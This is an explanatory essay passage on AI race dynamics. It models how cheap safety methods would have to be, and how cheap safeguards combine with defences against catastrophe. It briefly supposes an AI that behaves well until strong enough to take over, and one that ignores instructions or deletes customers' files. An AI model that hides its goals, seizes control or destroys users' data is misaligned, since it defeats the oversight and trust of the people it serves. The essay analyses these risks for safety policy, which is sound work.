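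The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives an idea of how cheap safety would have to be. In the earlier example with five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, making safety cheaper has the same effect as raising μ, because a given lead then pays for more of it:

| Cost of full safety | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|
| As in the original example | 83% |
| A quarter as much | 45% |
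| A twentieth as much | 12% |
| A hundredth as much | 2.5% |

Halving the disadvantage of using safety methods would therefore not be nearly enough. The disadvantage has to be small compared with the gaps between teams, because close rivals will fight over even a small advantage. When leading developers are a few months apart, a safety method that delays each new model by three months sets a developer back considerably, even if it costs little money.

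Every team in that model also understands the danger. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger sees no benefit in preventing a catastrophe, so it will adopt a safety method only if the method pays for itself, for instance by making the product more reliable or avoiding lawsuits. Some methods may do so, because an AI that ignores instructions or deletes its customers' files is hard to sell. RAND also argued in July 2026 that even modest advantages in resilience and managing risk could help companies that lost the race to advanced AI to pull ahead later.

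But customers reward developers for fixing visible faults, so an AI that behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to take over would sell just as well as a safe one. The market would supply protection against such a takeover only if the same cheap method happened to prevent the visible faults too, or if a law made developers pay for that protection.

Reckless developers would also have to be able to get the method and use it properly. Barten and Martin suggest using AI to copy the best safety measures to less careful companies, academics and open-source projects. That would save these developers the expense of research, but a company that invented a method would have to be willing to share it. Developers would also have to gain nothing by removing the safeguards. If an AGI worked 10 per cent faster without them, somebody would probably remove them, and anyone who could download the model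 could try.

Cheap safeguards and strong defences could reduce the risk far more together than separately. Suppose 180 developers can build dangerous AGI, each has a 1 per cent chance of leaving out the safeguards, and every system without them causes a catastrophe unless it is stopped. Without defences, the chance of a catastrophe is 84 per cent. It is also 84 per cent if all 180 developers leave out the safeguards but universal defences have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each system. If developers rarely leave out the safeguards and the defences are also in place, the chance falls to about 1.8 per cent.

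That figure assumes the safeguards and the defences fail independently. If nearly every developer adopted the same cheap method and it had a hidden flaw, the defenders' AIs would have that flaw too.
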